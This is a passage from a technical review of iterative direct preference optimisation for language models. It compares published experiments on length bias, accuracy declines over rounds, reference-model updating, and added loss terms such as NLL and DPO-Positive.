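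AlpacaEval compares the answers with those of GPT-4 Preview on 805 questions. Without the penalty, the plain win rate nearly doubled between the first round and the third. (The paper's text gives the length-controlled rate as 12%, but its results table shows 45.5%, which is 12 points below the plain rate.) Over the same rounds, the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests, fell from 22.1% to 18.1%. A developer who tracked only AlpacaEval would have continued training, although the Arena-Hard results favoured stopping after the first round. Even with the penalty, the Arena-Hard win rate was slightly lower after three rounds than after one.

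The paper does not give the unit for these lengths, but it is almost certainly characters, because two answers printed from the penalised model, whose average is 2,045, are each roughly 2,000 characters long. An average of 5,600 characters is about 900 words.

The extra length in the printed answers is largely repetition. Asked why the moon is visible during the day, the unpenalised model gives six numbered reasons and a summary. It then adds two more paragraphs, a second numbered list with much the same reasons, another summary, and a third list introduced with "To clarify the points above and summarize". Asked how to teach a cat French, it advises patience in three lists and is starting another example when it reaches the token limit.

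The answers are less fluent only in that they are repetitive. Nearly every sentence is grammatical, so perplexity would probably not reveal the problem. The penalty made the answers shorter but did not make them reliable. For example, the penalised model's answer about the moon includes the false claim that it is easiest to see in the daytime near a new moon.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, found a strong length bias in the labels. They took models already trained with DPO and labelled new answers using the implicit reward, which compares the latest policy with the one before it. In the first round of this labelling, the winning answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losing ones. The dataset used for the original DPO training had almost no length difference.

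They suggest that the bias comes from annotators who prefer wordy answers. Another explanation is that the implicit reward is defined by a response's log-ratio, which is a sum over its tokens. When the policy writes the text, the expected contribution of each token, given the text before it, is a KL divergence, which cannot be negative. Longer answers therefore tend to have higher implicit rewards regardless of quality.

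Chen and colleagues subtracted a small amount from the reward for each character, which brought the average difference to −21. They also mixed pairs from the original dataset into each round so the policy would not depend entirely on its own labels. Length-controlled win rates rose by 8.0 points for one starting model and 9.4 for another.

Answers also grew longer when the policy explicitly graded its own answers. In the self-rewarding experiment by Yuan and colleagues, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% before DPO to 15.4% after one round and 20.4% after two. The average answer grew from 1,092 characters to 1,552 and then 2,552, so some of the rise in win rate may be due to length.

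### Declines despite correct labels

The decline that Su and colleagues found is hard to attribute to random noise or to a judge's bias towards longer answers. They first trained Llama-2-7B on 100,000 maths examples. The model then wrote five answers to each DPO training question. They sorted the answers into right and wrong using an answer key, had the model grade each one from 0 to 5, and paired the highest-graded right answer with the highest-graded wrong one.

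All these questions were about time but needed no arithmetic, such as which of two causes is more plausible. On new questions of the same kind, accuracy fell from 81.5% after one round to 80.9% after two and 80.1% after three, a decline small enough to be due to chance with 1,900 test questions. On time questions that need arithmetic, which the pairs did not cover, accuracy fell from 63.9% to 62.1% and then 57.8%, a drop well beyond sampling error. The original Llama 2 had scored 56.4% on these before its maths training, so the two extra rounds of DPO removed most of the improvement over that score.

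Su and colleagues suggest that one round was enough and that further training did harm. Their settings support this, since each round of DPO lasted nine epochs, compared with one in most of the other runs. Three rounds at the same settings would total 27 epochs. The choice of pairs may also have contributed, because the best-graded wrong answer probably resembles the best-graded right one. Razin and colleagues found that pairs of similar answers cause more likelihood displacement. Some labels may still be bad despite the answer key, because a model can pick the right option in a multiple-choice question for the wrong reasons.

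The model in Liu and colleagues' length-penalised run also got worse at arithmetic. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, was 73.7% after the first round, 66.4% after the second and 65.8% after the third, while its chat win rate rose by 21 points. Most of this loss is hidden in its average over six standard tests, which fell by only about one point.

Narrow training does not always damage other skills. Tu and colleagues trained a maths model for six rounds on English maths problems. Its accuracy rose from 64.0% to 68.5% on Chinese maths problems, and from 58.3% to 59.3% on science and engineering questions.

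### Plateaus and reused prompts

The evidence that runs stop improving because they train repeatedly on the same prompts is weak. Rashidinejad and Tian divided the UltraFeedback prompts into three parts so that no round reused a prompt, and their DPO baseline still levelled off. Its length-controlled win rate rose from 33.4% before training to 40.0%, 42.2% and 42.4% after successive rounds. On Arena-Hard it rose from 23.0% to 31.6%, 37.8% and 38.8%, so most of the slowdown came in the third round rather than the second.

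Rashidinejad and Tian's method adds an entropy term to the objective and softens the labels of rarely compared responses. On the same three-part schedule it reached 41.4%, 43.5% and 46.6%, gaining more in the third round than in the second. The plateau in ordinary DPO is therefore probably due more to the objective than to the prompts. The baseline follows the recipe of *RLHF Workflow*, so it probably kept a fixed reference, for which the theory predicts a plateau.

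In the same paper, a single round of DPO on all 61,000 prompts gave a length-controlled win rate of 44.2% and an Arena-Hard win rate of 38.4%. Three rounds, each on a third of the prompts, did no better overall. This conflicts with the maths experiment by Pang and colleagues, in which adding a second round improved accuracy more than doubling the first round's data did. The benefit of generating new answers for each round may depend on the task, or on whether a reward model or an answer key supplies the labels.

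Tu and colleagues used the same 7,500 or so training questions in all three rounds. They selected preference pairs partly with a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, and retrained it every round on new solutions annotated by another language model, DeepSeek-V3. Average accuracy rose from 56.7% before DPO to 62.7%, 64.0% and 65.8% after successive rounds. Most of the third-round gain came from one of the four tests, Minerva Math, where accuracy rose from 28.7% to 34.2%. On another, based on Chinese university entrance exams, it fell from 63.4% to 62.6%.

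Their results also suggest a loss of diversity. They scored both the model's single most likely solution and a majority vote over 64 sampled solutions. Over three rounds, the single-solution score rose by 9.1 points, but the majority-vote score rose by only 4.0, from 66.3% to 70.3%, so the gap between them shrank from 9.6 points to 4.5. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the model more reliably giving the answer it already gave most often. That would help someone who asks only once, but it would leave later rounds with fewer new solutions to learn from.

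For the six-round run, Tu and colleagues used 8,000 harder problems and an answer key. Performance nearly stopped improving after three rounds. They then raised the sampling temperature, which makes less likely tokens more common, from 0.7 to 1.0 for two rounds and to 1.2 for the last. They report that the more varied solutions brought further gains. Average accuracy on five tests rose from 32.0% before training to 48.2% at the end, about equal to that of three models trained with reinforcement learning.

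No run kept the original temperature for the last three rounds, so the effect of the change is uncertain. The run does show that six rounds on the same questions need not cause a decline. Its average answer grew from 667 tokens to 881, much less than in the unpenalised chat run. Repeated DPO also seems to have reduced rambling in this run. In one printed example, the starting model answers the question and then goes on to unrelated problems, while the trained model answers, checks once and stops.

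### Pairs without reliable labels

Wang and colleagues experimented with conversations in which a user complained about an answer. In their iterative DPO baseline, the policy wrote the chosen response after seeing the complaint and an instruction to improve, and wrote the rejected response without seeing either. They assumed that the chosen response was better and did not have a judge compare the two.

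The 7-billion-parameter model scored 48.7 on WildBench, a test built from real users' requests, before the first round. With about 11,000 pairs per round, it fell to 46.3 and then 46.2. The 14-billion-parameter model also ended below its starting score of 55.1 with this much data. With about 4,000 pairs, it dropped to 51.8 in the first round and recovered to 56.6 in the second.

In a longer test, Wang and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model for five rounds. The baseline performed best after the first round and then declined. They attribute the decline to chosen and rejected responses becoming too similar, which weakens the training signal. But a weaker signal would slow training, which would explain a plateau better than a decline. Likelihood displacement, which also increases as the responses become more similar, could explain a decline, but nobody measured it in this run.

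Their own method, DRIFT, keeps the answer that the user complained about as the rejected response and draws a new chosen response from the policy each round. Its score rose to 52.5 by the fourth round, then slipped to 51.2 in the fifth. This fits poorly with the squeezing explanation. Many of the rejected answers came from ChatGPT, and training lowered the probability of the same ones round after round. Ren and Sutherland's analysis predicts the most squeezing in this situation, yet quality held up for longer than in the baseline, where the policy wrote both responses.

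Scores fell most steeply with a third method, SPIN, which uses an existing answer as the chosen response and the policy's own as the rejected one. On the UltraFeedback data, the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 48.7 to 35.1 and then to 25.9. Wang and colleagues suggest that a fixed set of chosen answers becomes outdated. It may also be that many of these answers were never better than the policy's own. The labels would then have been consistently biased from the start, and the effect would have accumulated over the rounds.

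### Industrial practice and missing measurements

Meta's six post-training rounds for Llama 3 are the best-known industrial example, but the published scores are for the finished models, so they do not show whether any round made the model worse. In each round, Meta restarted from the pretrained model and collected new comparisons. It also averaged the parameters of models trained with different data or settings, and added a negative log-likelihood (NLL) term with a weight of 0.2 to the DPO loss to preserve the format of the answers and stop the probability of chosen responses from falling. Because Meta used all these measures together, the final scores cannot show how much each one helped.

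By March 2025, Tu and colleagues had noticed companies and research groups using iterative DPO as a less compute-intensive substitute for reinforcement learning when they did not need the best performance. Their six-round run took about a day on four graphics processors. But they expected models to stop improving during long DPO training because DPO explores too little.

Few experiments are long enough to test that expectation. Of the runs described here with a score for every round, only the six-round maths run and the five-round comparison by Wang and colleagues go past four rounds. The sampling temperature changed halfway through the maths run, and the baseline in the comparison was already declining by round 2. Neither shows what happens when a run with good labels and constant settings continues well beyond its plateau.

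None of the scores in the opening table measures fluency. The evidence of repetition is the answers that Liu and colleagues printed, and they do not report how common such answers were in each round.

Diversity has received slightly more attention. Wang and colleagues sampled 128 responses from each method for each of 50 prompts, mapped them by meaning, and measured how much of the high-reward area each method covered. DRIFT covered more than SPIN or iterative DPO at both model sizes. The comparison is between methods, not rounds, so it does not show when the baseline's answers began to narrow or whether they narrowed before its quality fell.

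## Experiments that change the reference or the starting model

When a model gets worse over repeated rounds of DPO, the cause could be the new training pairs, the new reference or the new starting model. Some experiments change fewer of these at once. The cleanest use the same fixed dataset and starting model as ordinary DPO, and update only the reference during a single pass over the data. This often improved the model, as long as the reference wasn't updated too often.

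### Updating the reference within one run

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, called this method trust region DPO, or TR-DPO. It has two versions. A hard update copies the policy's parameters into the reference every τ training steps. A soft update happens at every step and moves the reference part of the way towards the policy:

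$$\theta_{\mathrm{ref}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$$

Here θ are the policy's parameters and $\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the reference's. Setting α = 0 gives ordinary DPO. The last term is the previous reference rather than the original model, so for any α above zero the original model's share of the reference keeps shrinking. At α = 0.6, it is about 0.01% after ten steps.

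The argument for updating the reference is that the loss flattens as the margin *m* grows. Its curvature, σ(*m*)(1 − σ(*m*)), falls from 0.25 at a margin of zero to 0.10 at 2 and 0.007 at 5, and its gradient shrinks too. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that once a run starts to lower the probability of both responses, the loss soon becomes too flat for training to reverse the fall. Copying the policy into the reference resets every margin to zero and restores the curvature.

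This argument has gaps. A reset makes the gradient stronger but doesn't change its direction. If the chosen response is losing probability because it resembles the rejected one, as in Razin and colleagues' experiments, stronger updates could make it fall faster. The argument also applies less well to IPO, whose squared-error loss has the same curvature at every margin, yet IPO gained more from reference updates than DPO did in the main tests.

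A simpler explanation for both methods is that refreshing the reference allows changes to compound. At β = 0.1, IPO trains the two log-ratios to differ by 5, and after the reference is updated, it trains them to differ by another 5.

Gorbatovski and colleagues also reran the tree problem that Rafailov and colleagues had used to trace lost probability. They used the same single pair and averaged the results over 100 random seeds. Under ordinary DPO, part of the probability moved to sequences outside the pair. With α = 0.6 or τ = 8, the chosen sequence gained probability and the outside sequences lost it. They counted only seven of the tree's 25 outside sequences, so their plots may not account for all the probability. The problem also favours refreshing the reference, since its one label is always right.

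### How often to update

The researchers tested TR-DPO on real text by training Pythia models with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters on two datasets, Anthropic's dialogue preferences and comparisons of Reddit summaries. GPT-4 then compared the models' answers to 500 prompts with those of ordinary DPO. The researchers chose α = 0.6 and τ = 512 from tests on the smallest model, where TR-DPO won all four comparisons. On the two larger models, it won four of eight.

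Some of these differences are probably noise. With the reported batch size of 128, one epoch on the Reddit data takes about 573 steps. At τ = 512, the reference therefore changed only once, about 60 steps before the end, when the learning rate had dropped to roughly an eighth of its peak. The smallest model still beat ordinary DPO by 47.4% to 42.0%, but the standard error of that lead is about four points.

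The gains were larger for Llama-3-Base, an 8-billion-parameter model that received SFT before preference training on UltraFeedback. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 18.2% with ordinary DPO, 27.3% with soft updates (α = 0.8) and 27.7% with hard updates (τ = 32). On Arena-Hard, the win rates were 15.9%, 21.3% and 20.2%, in the same order.

The DPO scores come from an earlier paper whose set-up Gorbatovski and colleagues copied. The two settings were the best they tried on AlpacaEval 2 itself. But their own runs show the same trend, as the length-controlled win rate rises from 17.2% at α = 0.1 to 27.3% at α = 0.8.

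Llama-3-Instruct, Meta's chat version, gained less. Its length-controlled rate rose from 40.3% to 43.5% with soft updates and 42.8% with hard ones. The rate without length control rose much more, from 37.9% to about 47%, which suggests that its answers grew longer.

The next table compares update intervals. The numbers of updates follow from the dataset sizes and the batch size. The Pythia column gives wins and losses against ordinary DPO on the dialogue data, excluding ties.

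| Steps between updates (τ) | Updates, Pythia 2.8B | Wins and losses | Updates, Llama-3-Base | Length-controlled win rate |
|---:|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 16 | – | – | 29 | 26.4% |
| 32 | – | – | 14 | 27.7% |
| 64 | 19 | 29.6%, 51.0% | 7 | 24.3% |
| 128 | 9 | 39.8%, 40.0% | 3 | 21.7% |
| 256 | 4 | 41.0%, 35.0% | 1 | 20.3% |
| 512 | 2 | 41.8%, 34.2% | – | – |
| 1,024 | 1 | 42.8%, 34.6% | – | – |
| No updates | 0 | – | 0 | 18.2% |

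Llama-3-Base did best with 14 updates of the reference model, whereas Pythia did well with one to four and clearly lost with 19. The best setting for soft updates depended just as much on the model. Llama-3-Base did best at α = 0.8, but at that setting the small Pythia model lost 377 of 500 comparisons on the Reddit summaries. Training and generation became unstable when τ was below 16 or α was 0.9.

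Equal weighting of pairs is a likely cause of the instability. If the reference changed at every step, every margin would stay at zero, so every pair would keep the same weight in the gradient. Rafailov and colleagues found that a similar, unweighted version of DPO could make a model degenerate.

The success of soft updates is harder to explain. If they happen at every step, a reference with α = 0.6 trails the policy by less than one step on average, so soft updates should behave much like very frequent hard updates, which failed.

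### Quality at the same distance

If updating the reference only loosened the KL penalty, a smaller β would work just as well. To test this, Gorbatovski and colleagues trained the small Pythia model with a range of β values and measured each policy's KL divergence from the SFT model. GPT-4 scored the policies' answers to 150 provocative prompts from 1 to 10 for coherence, correctness, detail, helpfulness and harmlessness.

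At small divergences, TR-DPO and ordinary DPO scored about the same. At larger ones, ordinary DPO got worse sooner, and TR-DPO reached a higher peak. TR-DPO also scored higher at equal diversity, measured by how much a model's outputs overlap. The direction the policy moves therefore seems to matter as well as the distance.

Ordinary DPO at β = 0.01 and TR-DPO at β = 0.03 ended equally far from the SFT model, but TR-DPO produced better answers and gave higher probability to both the chosen and the rejected responses in the dataset. Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that keeping probability from shifting to other texts matters more than suppressing rejected responses. They inferred this shift from the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses and did not measure the other texts.

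These scores are a poor measure of fluency, because the instructions to GPT-4 define a coherent response as one that stays on topic. Answer length is a better indicator. Models trained with TR-DPO usually wrote shorter answers than DPO models at the same divergence. But combining a fast-moving reference (α = 0.6) with a weak penalty (β = 0.01) made the model lose fluency within a single epoch, and its answers grew longer because it repeated words.

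### When the reference degenerates too

Updating the reference during training failed at first in image generation. In *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025) used a version of DPO for diffusion models, which produce an image by gradually removing noise. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 for 1,000 steps on human comparisons of images. When they updated the reference every 32 steps, about 31 times in all, the model lost its ability to generate plausible images.

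They suggest that the reference had drifted along with the policy. A reference that can no longer produce good images gives no useful penalty, so the policy degenerates further. Their remedy limits how far the reference can move but leaves the policy free to explore. During training, they estimate how far the reference has moved from the original model, using the difference between the two models' denoising errors on a small sample of preferred images. Once the estimate passes a threshold, they freeze the reference.

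The limited update raised the average win rate against the original model from 69.4% to 76.8%, as judged by five automatic scoring models. Two further changes to how training treats the noise levels raised it to 78.8%. The full method beat ordinary DPO whether the reference changed every 32, 64 or 128 steps. Without the limit, however, quality fell sharply as updates became more frequent.

Kang and colleagues also tried other ways to let the policy move further. Raising the learning rate fivefold made the model collapse, with an average win rate of 24.4%. Dividing β by five left the average almost unchanged, at about 69.5%, and so did returning the reference to the original model whenever it passed the threshold. (β is in the thousands here, because the diffusion loss has a different scale.)

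The last result suggests that some movement of the reference is useful in itself. The merged reference in *TPMM-DPO* is a similar compromise, since it follows the policy but is still partly made up of earlier models. Neither study shows how far a reference for a language model can safely move, and an automatic score for images can't measure repetition or grammar.

### Refreshing between stages and rounds

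sDPO refreshes the reference more slowly than TR-DPO, only between portions of a fixed dataset. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *sDPO*, tested it on SOLAR, a 10.7-billion-parameter model. They first trained on about 12,000 pairs that the starting model already ranked fairly well, and then on about 60,000 harder ones.

sDPO averaged 74.3 on four multiple-choice tests, against 72.7 for ordinary DPO on all the data at once. But when the pairs were divided at random, sDPO scored 72.6. The refreshed reference therefore did not help by itself, and the order of the data seems to explain the gain. The easy-to-hard order was not tried with a fixed reference, so the order and the refreshed reference might still work best together. The multiple-choice tests compare the probabilities of prepared answers and would not reveal a loss of fluency. On EQ-Bench, where the model writes its answers, sDPO scored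 68.8 and ordinary DPO 61.0.

An earlier test changed only the reference. Two 7-billion-parameter models were each trained on UltraFeedback with three different references: a copy of the starting model, a 70-billion-parameter model, and another developer's DPO-trained 7B model. The DPO-trained reference gave the best average for both models, about 1.3 points above the copy. The 70-billion-parameter reference did worse than the copy for one model and half a point better for the other.

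Kim and colleagues describe the reference as a lower bound that the policy learns to exceed. They measure this bound as the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, averaged over the UltraFeedback pairs. It was −38.6 for the SFT model and −25.1 after the first stage, which used other data. After the second stage, which used UltraFeedback, it rose to 84.4. They read this as over-fitting and warn against using an existing model as the reference when it may have been trained on the same pairs.

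The danger depends on which model the policy starts from. If the SFT model were trained against that last reference with β = 0.1, its average margin would start at about −12, and nearly every pair would have full weight in the gradient. A policy that starts as a copy of the reference has a margin of zero at first, however over-fitted both models are, so the loss doesn't reveal the over-fitting.

*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) adapts DPO to maths problems that a model solves over several turns, and directly compares updating the reference each round with keeping it fixed. When the reference was updated each round, a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model's accuracy on grade-school problems rose from 77.5% after SFT to 81.5%, 82.5% and 83.9% over three rounds. On the harder MATH test, it rose from 46.1% to 49.1%, 49.7% and 51.2%. When the reference stayed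 fixed at the SFT model, the final model was "much worse".

The theory predicts this if the labels are good, since a fixed reference limits how far the policy can follow them. The gain may again reflect greater reliability more than new ability. When *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* counted a problem as solved if any of several attempts was right, preference training helped only when the number of attempts was small. With more than 16 attempts, the trained models did about as well as the SFT model.

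### Training a model to prefer its own recent outputs

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* uses 100 pairs in its first round. The chosen responses express a trait such as "lucky", a superstitious optimism, and the rejected ones come from the initial model. In every later round, the latest policy writes the chosen responses and the initial model writes the rejected ones. Nobody judges which response is better, so the labels by design reward any drift from the initial model.

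The experiments used β values of 0.025, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. Each round after the first used 40, 80, 120 or 160 pairs, which gave only 20 to 80 updates with one epoch per round and two pairs per batch. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers to twelve questions per trait for trait strength and coherence, each from 1 to 100.

When each round continued from the previous policy, the "lucky" trait grew in every run with at least 80 pairs per round. "Bliss", a mystical and effusive tone, grew strongly and became extreme in some runs. Misanthropy grew moderately, and a tendency to give harmful advice hardly grew. The "lucky" trait also grew when the policy from two rounds earlier wrote the rejected responses, so its growth did not require a contrast with the initial model.

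When each round restarted from the initial model, the traits mostly stayed level. They grew somewhat with a constant learning rate and 600 pairs per round, but stopped growing after the second round.

Carrying weights forward did not by itself make a trait grow. The same paper repeatedly trained a model on documents it had written, without restarting and without preference pairs, and found no significant growth. Growth was reliable only when DPO pushed the policy towards its own responses and away from an older model's.

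### Short sentences and a rising branching factor

Judged coherence mostly stayed high while the traits grew. In the "lucky" experiments, it fell sharply in only three runs, which combined many updates with a weak penalty: one with 120 pairs per round and β = 0.025, and two with 160 pairs per round and β of 0.025 or 0.05.

The score did not reflect a change in style. By the fourth round of a representative DPO run, the average sentence was far shorter. One "bliss" answer includes "You aren't the storm. You're the shore. You're not broken. You're not failing." Each sentence is grammatical, and a judge who reads one answer may find it coherent, but the pattern continues throughout the reply. The paper also calculates perplexity on short blocks of text, because repetition makes long passages look predictable.

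The experimenters measured diversity by the branching factor, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model has for each next token. A branching factor of 2 corresponds to a coin toss at each token. For each prompt, they sampled five answers, averaged −log π per token and took the exponential.

The branching factor rose as the "lucky" trait grew, so the trait did not spread through entropy collapse. In the three incoherent runs, the branching factor dropped sharply after the second or third round. This is only partly consistent with the squeezing effect, which Ren and Sutherland predict is strongest when the rejected responses are already unlikely. The rejected responses came from the initial model and should have become less likely each round. Squeezing would lower the branching factor from the start, but it fell only in the most aggressive runs.

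### Starting model or reference?

The restarted runs also went back to the original reference, but the theory suggests that the starting model mattered more. If one model writes all the chosen responses and another writes all the rejected ones, the reward that best fits the labels is the log ratio of the two models' probabilities.

Suppose the latest policy's odds of giving a superstitious answer are twice the initial model's. At β = 0.1, the next round's optimal policy has odds 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the reference's. Its odds are therefore 1,024 times the initial model's if the initial model is the reference, and 2,048 times if the latest policy is.

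Either reference would therefore lead to extreme growth if training reached the optimum. The restarted runs probably stayed level because 20 to 80 small updates move the policy only a little way towards the optimum, and each restart undoes that movement. This would also explain why the longer rounds with 600 pairs produced some growth. If so, restarting protects less against growth when rounds are long. Researchers could test this by continuing from the latest policy while keeping the original reference, and by restarting the policy while refreshing the reference.

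Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, come closer to isolating the effect of the starting model, although they studied RLHF, not DPO. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains the policy by reinforcement learning on scores from a separate reward model. In each of four rounds, they collected new comparisons, trained a new reward model and then trained a 410-million-parameter policy. A much larger reward model replaced human judges and provided the measure of true quality.

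Restarting from the SFT model was the most robust choice. Policies that continued from the previous round over-optimised again in the second round, and their average true score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Runs that combined old and new comparisons in the same way but restarted from the SFT model improved every round. Runs that started from an average of the previous round's initial and final parameters improved steadily on average, but the worst of them did not recover.

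The KL penalty here was so weak that a divergence of 200 reduced the reward by only 0.02, so the choice of reference probably made little difference. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to recover to falling entropy. When a policy produces only a narrow range of responses, even a better reward model has few distinct responses to rank. DPO would have the same difficulty if all its pairs came from the current policy, but pairs from a fixed dataset or from other models could still include better answers.

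They also point out that restarting limits how much a policy can gain from continued optimisation. For DPO, that reduction might be small when the new pairs carry forward what the policy learned in earlier rounds, but none of these studies measured it.

### Why refreshing can help in one run and harm over many

Updating the reference within a single run changes which model the penalty compares the policy with, but adds no training steps. In the TR-DPO experiments, the learning rate also declined towards zero, so late updates to the reference could have only a small effect. A new round adds training steps and usually restarts the learning rate schedule. Fourteen reference updates in one epoch may therefore move a policy less than three full rounds would.

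The benefit of a new reference also depends on how far the policy has already moved. A new reference helps when too strict a penalty has kept the policy from reaching good responses, and it would probably have helped the fixed-reference maths runs. If the policy has already moved too far, a new reference weakens the restraint when it should be stronger. In the diffusion experiments, the same update schedule ruined the images without a limit on the reference and improved them with one.

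Label quality can also decline, even if the judge never changes. In an early round, a policy's responses to a prompt may differ widely in quality, so a judge with a slight preference for long answers still mostly picks the better one. After several rounds, the responses may be about equally good, so length decides more of the comparisons. Refreshing the reference lets the policy keep following those labels. Labels in a fixed dataset do not decline in this way, because the response pairs do not depend on the policy.

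In Liu and colleagues' unpenalised chat run, answers grew much longer over three refreshed rounds, which fits this account. In maths, an answer key can still separate right solutions from wrong ones after many rounds, but it provides fewer useful pairs once the policy solves most of the problems.

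## Experiments with added loss terms and different training data

A developer can also change the loss or the training pairs while keeping the same reference and starting model. The best-tested change is adding a negative log-likelihood (NLL) term, which raises the chosen response's probability. Pang and colleagues used it for up to four rounds on reasoning problems, and accuracy rose in every round.

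### The NLL term

Their loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

where $|y_w|$ is the length of the chosen response in tokens. They set α to 1 and β to 0.1, and refreshed the reference each round. The table gives the accuracy of their model, Llama-2-70B-Chat. The last column is for one round of plain DPO.

| Test | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Plain DPO, one round |
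|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 55.6% | 73.1% | 78.0% | 81.1% | 81.6% | 61.8% |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 77.8% | 84.8% | 86.2% | 86.7% | – | 82.8% |
| MATH (competition maths) | 12.5% | 17.7% | 19.9% | 20.8% | – | 12.4% |

The chosen GSM8K solutions gained probability during training with the added loss term but lost it without the term, especially when the model had first been trained on those same solutions with SFT. The margin between chosen and rejected solutions grew in every case.

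A fall in the probability of the chosen solutions can't fully explain plain DPO's weak scores, because on MATH that probability did not fall and accuracy still failed to improve. SFT on the chosen solutions alone was not enough either. It reached 65.2% on GSM8K and made the wrong solutions more likely along with the right ones.

The comparison with plain DPO stops after one round, so it doesn't show whether plain DPO would have declined later. Other parts of the procedure may also have helped prevent a decline. In each round, Pang and colleagues used held-out problems to choose the number of training steps. They also raised the sampling temperature in the later rounds, hoping to collect enough wrong solutions. On ARC, the number of pairs still fell from about 20,000 to 11,000 and then 5,000.

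The evidence on diversity is mixed. On GSM8K, a majority vote over 32 samples beat a single answer by 15.1 points before training and by 7.1 points after four rounds. On ARC the gap shrank from 5.1 points to 1.2, but on MATH it grew from 6.3 to 8.3.

The term adds little computation, because DPO already calculates the chosen response's probability. However, *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* reports that adding it to three rounds of multi-turn maths training made performance worse. That project's strongest model had three epochs of SFT before DPO, so the term may have had less to add. But SFT did not replace the term in Pang and colleagues' experiment, where plain DPO after SFT scored only 60.3% on GSM8K.

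### DPO-Positive and a worked example

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues introduced in 2024, acts only when the chosen response falls below its reference probability. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, compare it with the NLL term. If *m* is the margin and $r_w$ the chosen response's implicit reward, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(m - \lambda \max(0, -r_w)\big)$$

In the earlier pair, β = 0.1 and both responses have a reference log-probability of −50. Training may move the chosen and rejected log-probabilities to −40 and −60, or to −60 and −80, and the margin is 2 in both cases. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the chosen response's log-probability up and the rejected one's down, for 200-token responses with α = 1 and λ = 5.

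| Loss | Chosen, at −40 | Rejected, at −60 | Chosen, at −60 | Rejected, at −80 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DPO | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| DPO with averaged NLL | 0.017 | 0.012 | 0.017 | 0.012 |
| DPO with summed NLL | 1.012 | 0.012 | 1.012 | 0.012 |
| DPO-Positive | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.572 | 0.095 |

Pang and colleagues averaged the NLL term over tokens. In this example, the averaged term has a constant push of 0.005, a tenth of DPO's push at the start of a round. DPO's push falls to the same level when the margin reaches about 2.9. The formula that Cho and colleagues analyse sums the term over tokens instead, which makes it 200 times as strong here. Their warning that NLL can swamp the preference signal therefore applies much less to the averaged version.

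DPO-Positive does treat the two cases differently. When the chosen response has lost probability, DPO-Positive pushes it up 48 times as strongly as DPO does. It also pushes the rejected response down eight times as strongly, because the penalty reduces the margin inside the loss. The method can therefore raise the chosen response's probability while lowering the rejected response's probability faster than DPO would.

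Cho and colleagues found a related weakness in a small network with four prompts and four responses to each. DPO-Positive kept the chosen responses from becoming less likely, but some responses outside the pairs still became more likely. The NLL term was better at preventing this.

In another experiment, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback. Under plain DPO, the chosen and rejected responses both became less probable. With an added negative log-likelihood (NLL) term, the probability of the chosen responses approached 100%, which amounts to memorising them, and the policy moved far from the reference model. With DPO-Positive, the policy stayed close to the reference model.

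These differences nearly disappear at ordinary training lengths. On IFEval, a test of instruction-following with 541 prompts, the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 25.3 with DPO, 26.0 with NLL and 26.5 with DPO-Positive. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 72.7, 73.5 and 72.5, in the same order. Each figure comes from a single run, and gaps this small could be due to chance.

Cho and colleagues' method, Bounded-DPO, scored highest on both models, at 27.2 and 74.3. It replaces the policy's probability for the rejected response with an average of the policy's and the reference's. This average can't fall below half the reference's probability, so at β = 0.1 making the rejected response less likely adds at most 0.07 to the margin. Any further increase has to come from making the chosen response more likely. They trained for only one round and left iterative DPO to later work.

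*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) penalises the response that the reference model produces by always taking its most likely next token. In principle this opposes squeezing directly, but it could also suppress a good answer. The method is abbreviated DPOP, as is DPO-Positive, which is a different method.

### Smaller rounds and longer answers

*AIPO* compared round sizes and found that smaller, more frequent rounds scored higher and trained more stably. Shrinking the rounds further brought only marginal gains and required more switches between generating and training. The project settled on 20,000 pairs per round, or about 78 updates.

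The type of training data partly caused the growth in answer length. The project trained Mistral-7B-Instruct for one epoch on 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs, using the same reward model to rank either the dataset's responses or the policy's own. Using the policy's own responses instead of the dataset's raised the length-controlled win rate from 20.8% to 23.7% and the average answer length from 1,623 characters to 2,198. The plain win rate rose much more, from 16.4% to 25.2%.

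*AIPO* attributes the growth in length to the similarity of self-generated responses, which are hard for a reward model to rank. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the policy's own pairs averaged 0.86 and the dataset's 0.64. The proposed remedy changes the weight of the reference in the loss:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s_\theta - (1+\alpha)\,s_{\mathrm{ref}}\,]\big)$$

Here $s_\theta$ is the policy's log-probability for the chosen response minus that for the rejected one, and $s_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same difference under the reference model. Setting α = 0 gives ordinary DPO. When α is above zero, a pair gets more weight if the reference model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. The full method adds an averaged negative log-likelihood (NLL) term.

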